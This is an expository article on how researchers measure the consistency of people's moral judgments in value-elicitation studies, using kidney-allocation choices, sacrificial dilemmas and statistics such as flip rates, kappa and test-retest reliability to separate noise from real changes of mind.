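# Measures of moral consistency in studies that elicit people's values

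## What a consistency measure can and cannot show

A consistency measure is a number that shows how well one person's answers to moral questions fit together. It doesn't show whether the answers are right. Researchers use it mainly in value-elicitation studies, which ask people moral questions to learn what they value and how they weigh those values. Psychologists run these studies to understand moral judgment, health bodies to prepare for setting priorities among patients, and AI researchers to find out which values a system ought to follow. In some pilots, an AI system helps participants reflect, and someone must then judge whether their answers improved or only changed.

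### One kidney, two patients

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people recruited online hundreds of cases in which a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Each item (one moral question as a participant sees it) was a pairwise comparison, which asks which of two options is morally better. In one item, Patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, had two elderly dependents, had waited five years, could work 10 hours a week afterwards and was of normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependent, had waited seven years, could work 30 hours and was overweight. Participants had to pick one of the two patients.

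Participants saw 60 items in a session and could come back for up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients' features were random in most items, but six items returned in every session. The patients in these were sometimes swapped between left and right, and their features were listed in a new order, to make the items harder to recognise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of the same design in *Moral Change or Noise?*. It described patients by eight features, including past violent crimes and drinks per day before diagnosis, and its analysis covered 404 people who had completed at least three sessions.

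Nobody runs such a study for the sake of the sixty answers. The aim is to recover the weights behind them. Both teams used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, which for one participant reads

ln [ P(choose A) / P(choose B) ] = Σ β_F × (A_F − B_F)

where A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on a feature F, and β_F is the weight that the participant puts on that feature. Take someone who cares only about years of life gained, with a weight of 0.08 per year, and years already waited, with a weight of 0.05. In the item above, Patient A's five extra years of life add 0.40 and the two fewer years of waiting take away 0.10. The sum is 0.30, which makes the chance of choosing A about 57%. Raise the weight on waiting to 0.20 and the two considerations cancel, so the model predicts a coin toss. Once researchers have the weights, they can predict the person's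 choice between patients whom that person never saw.

Weights of this kind can end up in policy. In early 2022 the US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the country's rules for allocating organs, asked people to compare eight kinds of kidney candidate in pairs. About two thirds of the 431 participants were professionals at transplant hospitals (Larkin 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*). Participants rated each pair from 1 (the two matter equally) to 9 (one matters extremely more). The network turned the ratings into weights to inform a committee that was building a single score to rank candidates. Medical urgency received the highest weight and living near the donor hospital the lowest. The same method would have produced equally precise-looking weights from careless ratings.

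### Marking answers without an answer key

Unlike a mathematics test, the kidney item has no answer key, and neither the majority's answer nor a panel of ethicists can supply one. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, the Patient A described above received 63% of the choices. Marking the other 37% as mistakes would rule out in advance the disagreement that the study was designed to find. Relying on a panel would shift the problem to choosing the ethicists.

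That leaves the pattern within a single person's answers. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, used this pattern to assess expert judges, whose skill is often hard to establish directly. They argued that expertise requires both telling different cases apart and treating similar cases alike. Their index is a ratio built from measures of both, and in two studies it separated experts from nonexperts. The first requirement is easy to forget. A participant who always answers "the patient on the left" treats similar cases alike, as long as nobody swaps the sides, but doesn't tell different cases apart.

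Moral philosophy gives a deeper reason to care about fit. In reflective equilibrium, the method that John Rawls described in 1971, a person starts from considered judgments, the ones they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. They look for principles that would account for those judgments, then revise both judgments and principles until the two agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, most interpreters take the method to be coherentist, meaning that a moral belief is justified by fitting into a whole system of beliefs. Critics reply that a coherent system can still be fiction, since someone who sincerely judges that morality requires random killing could bring the rest of their views into line with that. Defenders answer that the justification comes from the process, in which the person has tested their views against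 a wide range of principles and arguments. That answer does little for a survey, because a participant who gets through sixty kidney items in one sitting has not done this testing. If some of their answers conflict, the method would have them start by working on those conflicts.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a way to catch errors in AI systems on questions where no human knows the right answer. Each check is a rule that if some inputs are related in a certain way, the true answers must also be related in a certain way. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the forecaster puts that second chance at 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check cannot show which.

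Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists, which is disputed for questions about kidneys. The argument still works without this assumption if we replace "the true answer" with "the answer that expresses what this person thinks", but it then supports only the smaller conclusion that a participant who breaks the rule has given at least one answer that does not express a settled view of theirs.

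### Two families of measures

Invariance measures test the simplest rule, that an answer should stay the same when something morally irrelevant changes. Structural measures test whether answers to different items could all come from one ranking or one set of weights. Researchers mostly use six measures.

| Measure | Family | A failure in the kidney example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat stability | Invariance | The participant picks Patient A on Monday and Patient B, from the same pair, on Thursday. |
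| Invariance to wording and order | Invariance | The choice changes when the patients swap sides, or when "10% chance of rejection" becomes "90% chance of no rejection". |
| Preference reversals | Invariance | The participant chooses A over B but, rating each patient alone, gives B the higher rating. |
| Transitivity | Structural | The participant picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. |
| Coherence of quantitative tradeoffs | Structural | A year of life counts as much as two years of waiting, and a year of waiting as much as one dependent, yet a year of life counts as much as five dependents. |
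| Scope sensitivity | Structural | Twenty extra years of life move the judgment no more than five do. |

In a preference reversal, a person's ranking of the options changes with the elicitation mode, the form that the request for a judgment takes, such as choosing, rating, or naming the amount that makes two options equal. Because the mode should not matter, a reversal is a failure of invariance, although researchers find it by comparing two rankings. In tests of scope sensitivity, unlike in tests of invariance, an answer that never changes is suspicious.

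### How much inconsistency chance alone produces

People can give answers that don't match their own views because, for example, they misread the problem, misremember the information, combine it wrongly, forget what they decided, or press the wrong key (Birnbaum, 2013, *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*). The simplest model represents all such errors with a single error rate, e, the probability that an answer differs from the view the person holds at that moment.

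Now let a participant who thinks that Patient A should get the kidney answer the same item twice. Their view stays put, and a slip on one occasion makes a slip on the other no more and no less likely. The two answers disagree only if exactly one of them is a slip. The first can be wrong and the second right, with probability e(1 − e), or the first right and the second wrong, again with probability e(1 − e). So

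P(disagreement) = 2e(1 − e)

The flip rate is the share of repeated pairwise comparisons on which a person gives a different answer the second time. With an error rate of e = 0.10, it is 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18, or 18%, even though nobody has changed their mind. An error rate of 0.05 gives a flip rate of 9.5%, and 0.20 gives 32%. At 0.50, the person is answering at random and the flip rate is 50%.

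The formula also holds for a group whose members disagree. Suppose a share p of them favour Patient B. The pattern "A, then B" comes from B's supporters who slip the first time and A's supporters who slip the second time. Its total probability is p × e(1 − e) + (1 − p) × e(1 − e), which simplifies to e(1 − e) and so does not depend on p. The pattern "B, then A" has the same probability. The model can therefore be tested by checking whether the two patterns occur about equally often. In one of Birnbaum's invented data sets, 25 of 100 pairs of answers run from A to B and only 5 from B to A, and no single error rate fits that.

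Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic developed an early form of this model in 1971, for choices between lotteries, to find out how many preference reversals error alone would produce. Later versions let error rates vary. *Individual true and error model* (2020) describes models in which every choice has its own error probability, from 0 to 0.5. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, used two error rates per choice problem, with 220 participants who judged each problem four times. Varying error rates matter in studies of kidney allocation because Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were unstable mostly on close calls. If the error rate is zero on half of the items and 0.20 on the other half, the average is 0.10, but the flip rate is 16%, not the 18% that a uniform error rate of 0.10 would produce.

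A participant who thinks both patients have an equal claim, but has to pick one, does not fit the model, because they may pick differently next time without making a mistake. Their changed answers look the same in the data as a careless person's. If the study has no "equal" option, researchers cannot tell the two apart from these choices alone.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge any score by its reliability and its validity, and consistency scores do very differently on the two. Reliability is how much a score reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance. Validity is how well it measures what its users take it to measure, which here is the quality of moral judgment.

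The reliability of individual consistency scores is easy to confuse with the consistency of the answers themselves. Suppose every participant in a kidney study has the same error rate, 0.10, and answers six items twice. By luck alone, about 30% of them will show no flips, and about 8% will flip on three or more items. A researcher who compared "consistent" with "inconsistent" participants would be comparing lucky people with unlucky ones. The flip rate for the whole group could be quite precise even though the individual scores had no reliability. Adding repeated items would make each person's score more precise, but it would not make the scores reliable, because the participants all have the same error rate.

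A good way to test a consistency measure's validity is to score a benchmark responder, a simulated participant whose way of answering is known in advance. Boerstler and colleagues built one for another purpose, as a baseline of perfect consistency. It gives the kidney to whichever patient has waited longer, breaks ties by elderly dependents, and breaks any remaining ties by years of life gained. It never flips its answer, ignores which patient is on the left, and ranks every possible patient without a cycle, so it outscores nearly every human participant in the study. But hardly anyone would accept its choices as good judgment when it gives the kidney to a patient who has waited two years longer and would gain no life from it, rather than to one who would gain 25 years.

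Consistency does not prove that any answer is right. Inconsistency proves less than people tend to think. It shows that either at least one of the answers is an unreliable guide to what the person thinks now, or some difference between the items matters after all. For example, four days into the 2022 exercise, the transplant network reworded its description of a "very nearby candidate" to make clear that the other candidate was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight. If a participant had rated that pair differently before and after the change, the cause could have been carelessness or the flight. Every invariance measure depends on the moral premise that whatever changed should make no difference. That premise is safe when the options only swap left and right, but it needs an argument each time the wording changes.

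Failing a consistency check does not show that a judge is bad. Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. In about a fifth of 200,000 such positions, the engine's evaluations of the original and transformed boards differed by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each large difference means that at least one of the two evaluations was wrong, but the engine still plays far better than any human.

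To interpret any of the six scores, a reader needs to know what data it uses, what it reports, what value noise alone would produce, what it can detect, and how it can mislead. The flip rate uses pairs of answers to the same item and reports the share that differ. If each answer has an independent probability e of being an error, noise alone produces a flip rate of 2e(1 − e), which reaches 50% for someone answering at random. A flip rate higher than a plausible error rate would produce is a sign of careless answering, many close calls, or people changing their minds. A low flip rate is misleading when participants remember and repeat their earlier answers, or follow a simple rule such as "whoever has waited longer".

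## Repeat stability: asking the same question again

Repeat stability is the easiest of the six measures to collect. Researchers repeat a survey item later and check whether the participant gives the same answer. The measure also needs the weakest moral premise, because the two patients in the repeated item are the same. The hard part is turning the answers into a number. Researchers use at least five different scores, so two studies that each report "85% stable" may have found quite different things.

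### Five scores for the same answers

Suppose a participant sees one kidney item ten times and picks Patient A eight times. Boerstler and colleagues would call this 80% stable. Their score is the majority share, the share of answers that match the person's own most frequent answer. The flip rate for the same ten answers is a good deal higher than 20%. If someone picks Patient A on k out of n occasions, the share of all pairs of occasions with different answers is

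flip rate = 2k(n − k) / [n(n − 1)]

For k = 8 and n = 10, this comes to 32/90, or 36%. Over ten presentations, the flip rate for anyone who isn't perfectly stable is 1.1 to 2 times the share of their answers that differ from their usual one. The two figures are easy to confuse because both sound like "how often people change their answer".

The majority share also cannot fall below 50%, and a random responder's expected score depends on how often the item appears. Over two presentations, a random responder gives matching answers half the time, for a share of 100%, and different answers the other half, for a share of 50%, so the average is 75%. Over ten presentations, the average drops to about 62%. The table gives the expected majority share for a random responder and for two people who hold a fixed view but make independent errors.

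| Presentations of the item | Random answers | Error rate of 0.30 | Error rate of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 79% | 91% |
| 6 | 66% | 73% | 90% |
| 10 | 62% | 71% | 90% |
| 20 | 59% | 70% | 90% |

Someone who tosses a coin twice therefore gets a higher majority share, on average, than someone who answers ten times and gives their real view 70% of the time. This means majority shares from studies with different numbers of repeats are not comparable, at least for participants whose answers vary. The expected flip rate doesn't depend on the number of repeats. It is 50% for the coin-tosser and 42% for the other person, although a few repeats give only a rough estimate of it.

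Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of repeated answers that agree, and p_e is the share that would agree if answers on the two occasions were unrelated but each option kept its overall popularity. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If 86% of participants answer an item the same way twice and the two patients are equally popular, p_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.72. With the same 86% agreement but 90% of answers favouring Patient A, p_e is 0.82 and kappa is only 0.22.

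On items with an obvious answer, the correction for chance can reduce the score to almost zero. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' items, 99.2% of choices went to the same patient and the average majority share was 99.0%, meaning that about 1% of answers departed from the participant's own usual one. Nearly every choice of the other patient must therefore have been one of these departures, and kappa would be close to zero even though the item was one of the steadiest in the study. Kappa also requires "A" and "B" to have fixed meanings. They do when different participants answer the same item, but across one person's different items the labels are arbitrary, and swapping them on half of the items can change kappa without changing any answers.

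For ratings, psychologists usually report the test-retest correlation, which compares participants' scores on one occasion with their scores on the next. It measures whether people keep their places relative to each other. If three participants rate an action 2, 4 and 6 and a week later rate it 3, 5 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1, although nobody gave the same answer twice. The intraclass correlation can pick up such a shift. In its absolute-agreement form it is

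ICC = V_people / (V_people + V_session + V_error)

where V_people is the variance that comes from lasting differences between people, V_session the variance from shifts that everyone shares, and V_error the rest. For the three participants above it is 0.89. A common alternative leaves out V_session and gives 1 again, so an intraclass correlation means little until its user says which form it is.

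*To kill or not to kill* (Ni, Burns and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of instruments that measure life-and-death moral decisions, and graded agreement and reliability separately. This was sensible because everyone's answers can shift without changing the group's rank order, and small shifts can change the rank order substantially. The review judged only two instruments psychometrically sound, the Defining Issues Test and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale.

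### Dilemmas a week or a month apart

Boerstler and colleagues built on an earlier experiment with sacrificial dilemmas. The researchers in that experiment recruited 461 people online, nearly all of them British, and analysed data from the 288 who came back after six to eight days and passed an attention check both times. Participants read six dilemmas and rated whether the agent in each should sacrifice one person to save five, from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 for "neither". The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories less familiar.

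The overall test-retest correlation was 0.66, and for single dilemmas it ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. About half of the ratings changed, and about half of those changes stayed on the same side of the midpoint. But 14% of all ratings crossed it, from "should" to "should not" or back, moving by an average of 3.56 points. Another 11% or so moved onto or off the midpoint. Some psychologists use a single dilemma to sort people into utilitarians, who favour whatever does the most good, and deontologists, who hold to rules such as not killing. On these figures, about one participant in seven would switch groups within a week. Under the simple error model, an error rate of only about 8% is enough to produce a flip rate of 14%.

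The reversal rate and the correlation ranked the six dilemmas differently. On the transplant dilemma, 8% of participants reversed their judgment, the lowest share of the six, yet the correlation was the second lowest, at 0.61. On the baby dilemma, 12% reversed, but the correlation was the highest, at 0.74. This is probably because most participants firmly rejected killing for a transplant. When nearly everyone is at the same end of the scale, there is little rank order to preserve, and a few large reversals lower the correlation a lot. Reversals on the transplant dilemma were the largest of the six, averaging 4.55 points.

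The reversals also give some idea of how much six items can reveal about an individual. Of the 288 participants, 46% never reversed, 33% reversed on one dilemma, 16% on two, 4% on three and 1% on four. If every participant had had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, the expected shares would have been about 40%, 40%, 16%, 3% and under 1%. The main difference is that slightly more people than expected never reversed, so never reversing was mostly luck here too.

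Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, also found a correlation of 0.66, with 122 adults in two sessions at least eight days apart. The two figures are not directly comparable, though. The 0.66 for the seven-point ratings summarises correlations for single dilemmas, while Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five yes-or-no dilemmas. An average should be more stable than the individual answers, because slips on different dilemmas partly cancel out.

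In two further studies, with 130 and 327 adults, Helzer and colleagues had each participant make 32 judgments across eight contexts known to affect how utilitarian people's answers are. Participants kept their relative standing across contexts, and the researchers concluded that moral judgments are robustly consistent, at least on this dimension. This conclusion concerns rank order, so it would hold even if every change of context had shifted everyone's answers.

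Correlations can be higher when researchers combine many answers into a few scores. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes a study in which Luke and Gawronski retested American online workers after one month. The study used the CNI model, which requires four variants of each dilemma. In one dilemma, a hospital director can stop a virus from spreading by giving an infected student a drug that will kill her. The virus is deadly to children and the elderly in one variant and causes only stomach cramps in another. In the other two variants, the moral norm calls for action instead of forbidding it, because the student will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus. The model uses the pattern of answers to estimate a person's sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I).

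After a month, the correlations were 0.81 for C, 0.84 for N and 0.41 for I. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the parts of a test agree with each other in one sitting, was only 0.53 and 0.37 for I in the two sessions. In classical test theory, two scores with those alphas should correlate at no more than √(0.53 × 0.37) = 0.44, so 0.41 is close to the maximum and does not show that people's preference for inaction is unstable. The same calculation gives ceilings of 0.71 for C and 0.76 for N, which the observed correlations exceed. This can happen when people hold lasting views about particular dilemmas, which count as noise in alpha, or when they remember their answers from the first session.

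*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) found that sacrificial dilemmas and two questionnaires about morality performed similarly on three metrics of stability, even though philosophers designed the dilemmas to set moral concerns against each other. One questionnaire was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with short, general moral statements. Its five scales had correlations between 0.68 and 0.82 in one sample but between 0.46 and 0.75 in another, so a single figure for its stability would be misleading. By convention, psychologists often treat 0.70 as adequate.

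Group averages cannot replace any of these scores. Hannikainen (2018) had a panel re-evaluate several moral dilemmas after eight years and found no overall change. The result could be the same if no panel member had changed their mind or if a third had become more willing to sacrifice one person to save several and another third less willing.

### Kidneys, up to twenty times

Sacrificial dilemmas have people decide whether to act at all, but researchers who want to build people's values into AI systems mostly use pairwise comparisons, so Boerstler and colleagues had participants choose between two kidney patients. They recruited 30 people for their first study and analysed the 19 who answered at least half of the 600 items. For the second study they recruited 82 and analysed the 52 who met the same threshold. Each of the six repeated items appeared once per session in the first study and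 twice per session in the second, so a participant who finished the second study had seen each of them twenty times.

The researchers designed three of the repeated items to be easy and three to be controversial. In the second study, the majority share was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the easy items and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the controversial ones. Individual participants' shares ranged from 50% to 100% on the controversial items, and only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six. A majority share of 86% corresponds to a flip rate between 15%, if a few people answer at random and everyone else is steady, and 27%, if everyone is slightly unsteady. In the first study, only one of the items meant to be controversial divided participants, with a majority share of 89.7%. The other two had majority shares of 93.9% and 95.3%.

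Pressing the wrong key probably explains little of this inconsistency. After each choice in the second study, a window showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials on any repeated item. Carelessness does not explain it well either, because on the controversial items participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one item, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 seconds for the rest.

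Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 people and analysed 404, of whom 132 completed all five sessions. Each repeated item appeared twice per session, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. They report that participants changed their response 6–20% of the time, depending on the item. They define stability as the share of a person's responses that match that person's most common answer, so the 6–20% appears to count departures from that answer. If so, the rate at which two responses to the same item differ would be up to twice as high.

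They varied the difficulty of the items on purpose. In the two easiest items, one feature favoured one patient and the other seven favoured the other. Two items set two features against two, with the rest equal, and the two hardest set four against four. Participants were clearly steadier on the easiest pair. Keswani and colleagues also estimated how hard each item was for each participant, using the weights from the Bradley–Terry model:

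difficulty = −| Σ β_F × (A_F − B_F) |

A difficulty of zero means that the participant's weights favour neither patient, and the value becomes more negative as the choice becomes clearer. Stability fell by about four percentage points for each unit increase in difficulty.

Part of that link may be circular. The model turns weights into choice probabilities, so a participant who answers erratically gets small weights on everything, which makes every item look like a close call for them. Boerstler and colleagues guarded against this by rescaling each participant's weights to the same overall size. On the controversial items, they still found a correlation of 0.43 between a participant's stability and the gap between the two patients' scores. The difference in stability between easy and hard items does not depend on estimated weights, so the circularity does not affect the basic finding that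 people's answers change mainly when their own values nearly balance.

### What moves the score when nobody's values differ

Researchers can therefore largely determine a sample's measured stability by their choice of items. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, the easy items averaged about 99% and the controversial ones about 87%. The same participants would have averaged 97% on five easy items and one controversial one, but 89% on one easy item and five controversial ones. Keswani and colleagues tested 17 items on 67 people and picked six that covered a wide range of agreement between participants. This is a sensible way to study difficulty, but their overall average depends on the six items as much as on the 404 people. Researchers can address this problem by reporting stability item by item, including some items that divided a pilot sample, and comparing people or groups only on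 the same items.

Memory pushes scores up. Suppose a participant recognises a share m of the repeated items and simply copies the earlier answer, slips included. The flip rate becomes

(1 − m) × 2e(1 − e)

If a participant has an error rate of 0.10 but recognises half of the items and repeats their earlier answers to them, the flip rate is 9% instead of 18%, and the participant appears to make about half as many errors as they really do. A choice between two patients is also easier to remember than a rating on a seven-point scale.

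To prevent this, both kidney studies swapped sides and shuffled features. It is hard to tell how well that worked, because either memory or conviction could produce a low flip rate. Researchers could find out by showing participants old and new items at the end, asking which they had seen before, and comparing flip rates for the old items they recognised and the old items they didn't.

Randomly swapping sides also exposes participants who always pick the patient on the left, because their flip rate rises from zero to about 50%. However, the flip rate then mixes instability over time with a preference for one side. Researchers can tell the two apart if half of the repeats keep the original sides and half swap them.

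A longer interval also makes people less likely to remember their first answer, but it gives them more time to change their minds, so no length is ideal. Repeating some items within a session and others across sessions at least shows how much the score depends on the gap. If flips are as common after twenty minutes as after two weeks, gradual changes of view cannot explain many of them. The kidney studies that showed each repeated item twice per session provide the data for this comparison.

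Dropout probably raises scores too. Keswani and colleagues' main results cover 29% of their participants, and the dilemma experiment's main results cover 62% of its recruits. Participants who return on schedule and pass every attention check are presumably more careful than those who don't. Researchers can test this by comparing the two groups on items repeated within the first session, which both answered.

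Low variation between people affects only some of the scores. If a sample has a V_people of 4 and a V_error of 1, and the group's ratings don't shift overall, its intraclass correlation is 4/5, or 0.80. In a more like-minded sample with a V_people of 0.25 and the same error, the correlation drops to 0.25/1.25, or 0.20, although the participants are just as steady. A survey of transplant surgeons who largely agree could therefore look far less reliable than a survey of the general public. Reporting the spread between participants and the share of changed answers alongside the correlation would prevent this misreading.

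## Telling a change of mind from noise

High repeat stability isn't always desirable in a study of moral reflection. If participants spend an hour thinking through their views on kidney allocation, alone or with an AI system, researchers expect some answers to change. If 5% of answers flip afterwards, participants may already have had well-considered views, or the reflection may have had no effect. If 30% flip, many participants may have changed their minds, or the session may have confused them. To interpret either figure, researchers need to know how many answers would have flipped without the session.

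### Subtracting the noise

Suppose participants answer some pairwise comparisons twice before they reflect and once afterwards. Let d be the share of items on which the two earlier answers disagree, and D the share on which an earlier answer disagrees with the later one. On items where a participant's view stayed the same, the earlier and later answers still disagree with probability d, because of slips. On the share c of items where the view changed, the two answers match only if exactly one of them is a slip. That also has probability d, so they differ with probability 1 − d. Together,

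D = (1 − c)d + c(1 − d)

which rearranges to

c = (D − d) / (1 − 2d)

With d = 0.12 and D = 0.25, c is 0.13/0.76, or about 17%. Subtracting d from D would give only 13%, which is too low because slips also hide changes. Someone who changes their mind and then presses the wrong key seems not to have changed it.

Dividing by 1 − 2d magnifies any error in the data. An error of one percentage point in D moves c by 1.3 points when d is 0.12 and by 5 points when d is 0.40. When d is 0.50, the answers are random and the formula has no solution.

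### Where the correction goes wrong

The formula assumes that slips are independent, and they are not if participants remember their first answers. If memory within a session halves d from 0.12 to 0.06 while D stays at 0.25, the estimate of true change rises from 17% to 22%. If participants remember their answers from before the reflection, the estimate is too low. Slips in one session can also share a cause. Someone who is tired on Monday may misjudge an item the same way twice that day and judge it differently on Thursday. The within-session figure does not include this day-to-day noise, so the formula counts it as change.

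The formula also assumes that slips are equally common before and after. Reflection might make people more careful, or tire them out, and practice alone may have an effect. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, 241 people rated the same six dilemmas three times at weekly intervals. Between the first and second sessions 48% of ratings changed, and between the second and third 43% did. The correlation between sessions rose from 0.67 to 0.74. Researchers can drop the assumption of equal error rates if they repeat items within a session both before the reflection (d₁) and after it (d₂):

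1 − 2c = (1 − 2D) / √[(1 − 2d₁)(1 − 2d₂)]

If d₁ is 0.18, d₂ is 0.095 and D is 0.25, then c is 15%. A researcher who had only the earlier repeats would have estimated c at 11%.

A less obvious problem is that pooling easy and hard items can make the formula underestimate how many views changed. Suppose half of the items are easy and nobody slips or changes their mind on them, while on the other half the error rate is 0.20 and 20% of views change. The true average change is 10%, but the formula gives only 5% from the pooled figures of d = 0.16 and D = 0.196. Applying the formula to each item separately and averaging the results gives the right answer.

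Even a perfect estimate of c would include changes that the reflection did not cause, because participants read the news and talk to their families between sessions. The survey can also change their views. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) describes how answering questions can lead people to form firmer views or look for information, an effect that survey researchers call panel conditioning. A reflection study therefore needs a randomly assigned control group that answers the same items at the same intervals but does something unrelated in between. If c is 17% with reflection and 9% without, reflection added about 8 percentage points. The comparison also removes day-to-day noise that the formula counted as change, as long as this noise is equally common in both groups.

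### What a third measurement adds

Researchers who use ratings face a similar problem. *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (Replication Index, 2019) points out that a single test-retest correlation cannot separate measurement error from real change. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a method that separates them using three measurements. It works because random error lowers the correlation between any two sessions by the same amount, however far apart they are, while real changes accumulate and lower it more as the gap grows.

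Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, derives Heise's formulas. Write r₁₂ for the correlation between the first and second sessions, and so on. If reliability is the same in every session, then

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

stability from session 1 to session 2 = r₁₃ / r₂₃

where stability is the correlation that error-free scores would have. Suppose r₁₂ and r₂₃ are both 0.66, the figure that turned up in two experiments with sacrificial dilemmas. If r₁₃ is also 0.66, reliability is 0.66 and stability is a perfect 1, so all the movement is noise. If r₁₃ is 0.44, reliability is 0.99 and stability is 0.67, so nearly all the movement is real.

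Valera applied Heise's method to 74 adults who took a knowledge test before a three-day training course on family planning, straight after it, and six months later. The first two scores correlated at only 0.59, but the method put the test's reliability at 0.98 and the stability at 0.60. The test had therefore measured knowledge well, and the low correlation, which would normally suggest a poor test, arose because the training changed how the adults ranked in knowledge. In a second study, with 30 school students who watched a slide show about the environment, the method gave a stability above 1 for one attitude scale, which is impossible for a correlation.

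Results like that are a known weakness of Heise's method. According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low, and small departures from the assumed process of change can bias them badly. The method assumes that each true score depends only on the one before it. If reflection shifts people's views for a week and they then drift back, sessions 1 and 3 will resemble each other more than either resembles session 2. With r₁₂ and r₂₃ at 0.60 and r₁₃ at 0.80, the formulas give a reliability of 0.45 and a stability of 1.33.

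Kiley and Vaisey's test is about this drift. They contrast active updating, in which a person's new answer becomes the starting point for the next one, with settled dispositions, in which answers vary around a fixed baseline. To compare the two, they predict the third answer from the first two:

predicted y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here β is how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight given to the second. Someone who rates an action 2 and later 6 should give about 6 the third time if they have changed their mind, and about 4 if their view stayed the same and both answers were noise around it. A φ near 1 therefore points to lasting change, and a φ of 0.5 points to no change.

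Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, whose participants had answered three times over four years. Most of the change did not last. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) reanalysed the same questions with a method that also treats the first two answers as outcomes to explain. Analysing each of three panels separately gave 536 cases. The settled model fitted better in 71% of these and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Gun ownership was one of only three questions for which the updating model fitted better in every panel. This is reassuring, because changes in gun ownership would be expected to last.

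These figures provide little evidence of how much an hour of guided reflection could change people's attitudes, since nobody asked the survey's participants to reflect. They may also underestimate change in ordinary life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer panels that attitudes change after major life transitions. A settled pattern of answers doesn't imply a firm opinion, because people may improvise each answer from the same stock of considerations. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* examines this possibility with 544 questions from ten panels.

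The test also has limitations that matter for reflection studies. If reflection moved everyone one point in the same direction, the shift would appear in α and leave φ unchanged. Random error pulls φ towards 0.5. A few people who make large, lasting changes can raise φ, so it does not measure how many people changed.

A simpler check for pairwise comparisons is to ask participants again, some weeks later, about the items on which their answers changed after reflection. If a slip caused the change, it was as likely to be in the first answer as in the second, so half of the third answers on those items will match the second. With d = 0.12 and D = 0.25, about 76% of all third answers will match the second if every true change has lasted, and about 24% will match if everyone who changed their mind has changed it back.

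### Did people change their minds for reasons?

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* used three sessions to test the "reasons hypothesis", that people who change a moral judgment usually do so in light of reasons, such as a strong counterargument or a conflict with another of their beliefs. Changes made for reasons should generally last.

Most shifts in people's answers did not last. For each point that a participant's rating of a dilemma moved between the first and second sessions, it moved back by an average of 0.39 points between the second and third. In another team's data on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with sessions one to two and a half years apart, the figure was 0.32. It would be 0.5 if answers only varied randomly around a fixed view, and 0 if all changes lasted and were measured without error. On the simplest assumptions, roughly four fifths of the variation in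 the dilemma shifts was temporary, as was nearly two thirds of the variation in the questionnaire shifts.

Participants who had crossed the midpoint of the scale once were also more likely to cross it again, with odds about 7.6 times as high as for the others. Random error could explain this without some people being fickle, because one slip in the second session is enough to produce two reversals. If nobody changed their mind and the error rate was 8%, the odds ratio would be about 11.

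Participants filled in a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to look for evidence against one's own beliefs and revise them. Their scores did not predict the size of their shifts or how often they reversed.

Participants' own accounts gave the hypothesis no more support. In a related analysis of the same experiment, 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it with someone. They made 17% of the rating changes between the first two sessions and 19% of the reversals, barely more than their share of the sample. Some of them had not changed any rating.

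This null result is only weak evidence against the reasons hypothesis. As the thesis notes, the tests could have supported the hypothesis but could not reject it, since a participant might change their mind for a good reason one week and for a better one the next. Participants also just went about their lives between sessions, and fewer than half reported thinking about or discussing the dilemmas. The thesis suggests a more direct test, in which participants read arguments against some of their judgments between sessions. If reasons drive change, those judgments should change more than the rest. A reflection study with a control group is much the same test.

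### Changes in the weights

Repeated items show that an answer changed but not why. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model to each participant's 60 kidney choices in each session. They had every pair of models predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often the predictions agreed, correcting for chance in a way similar to Cohen's kappa.

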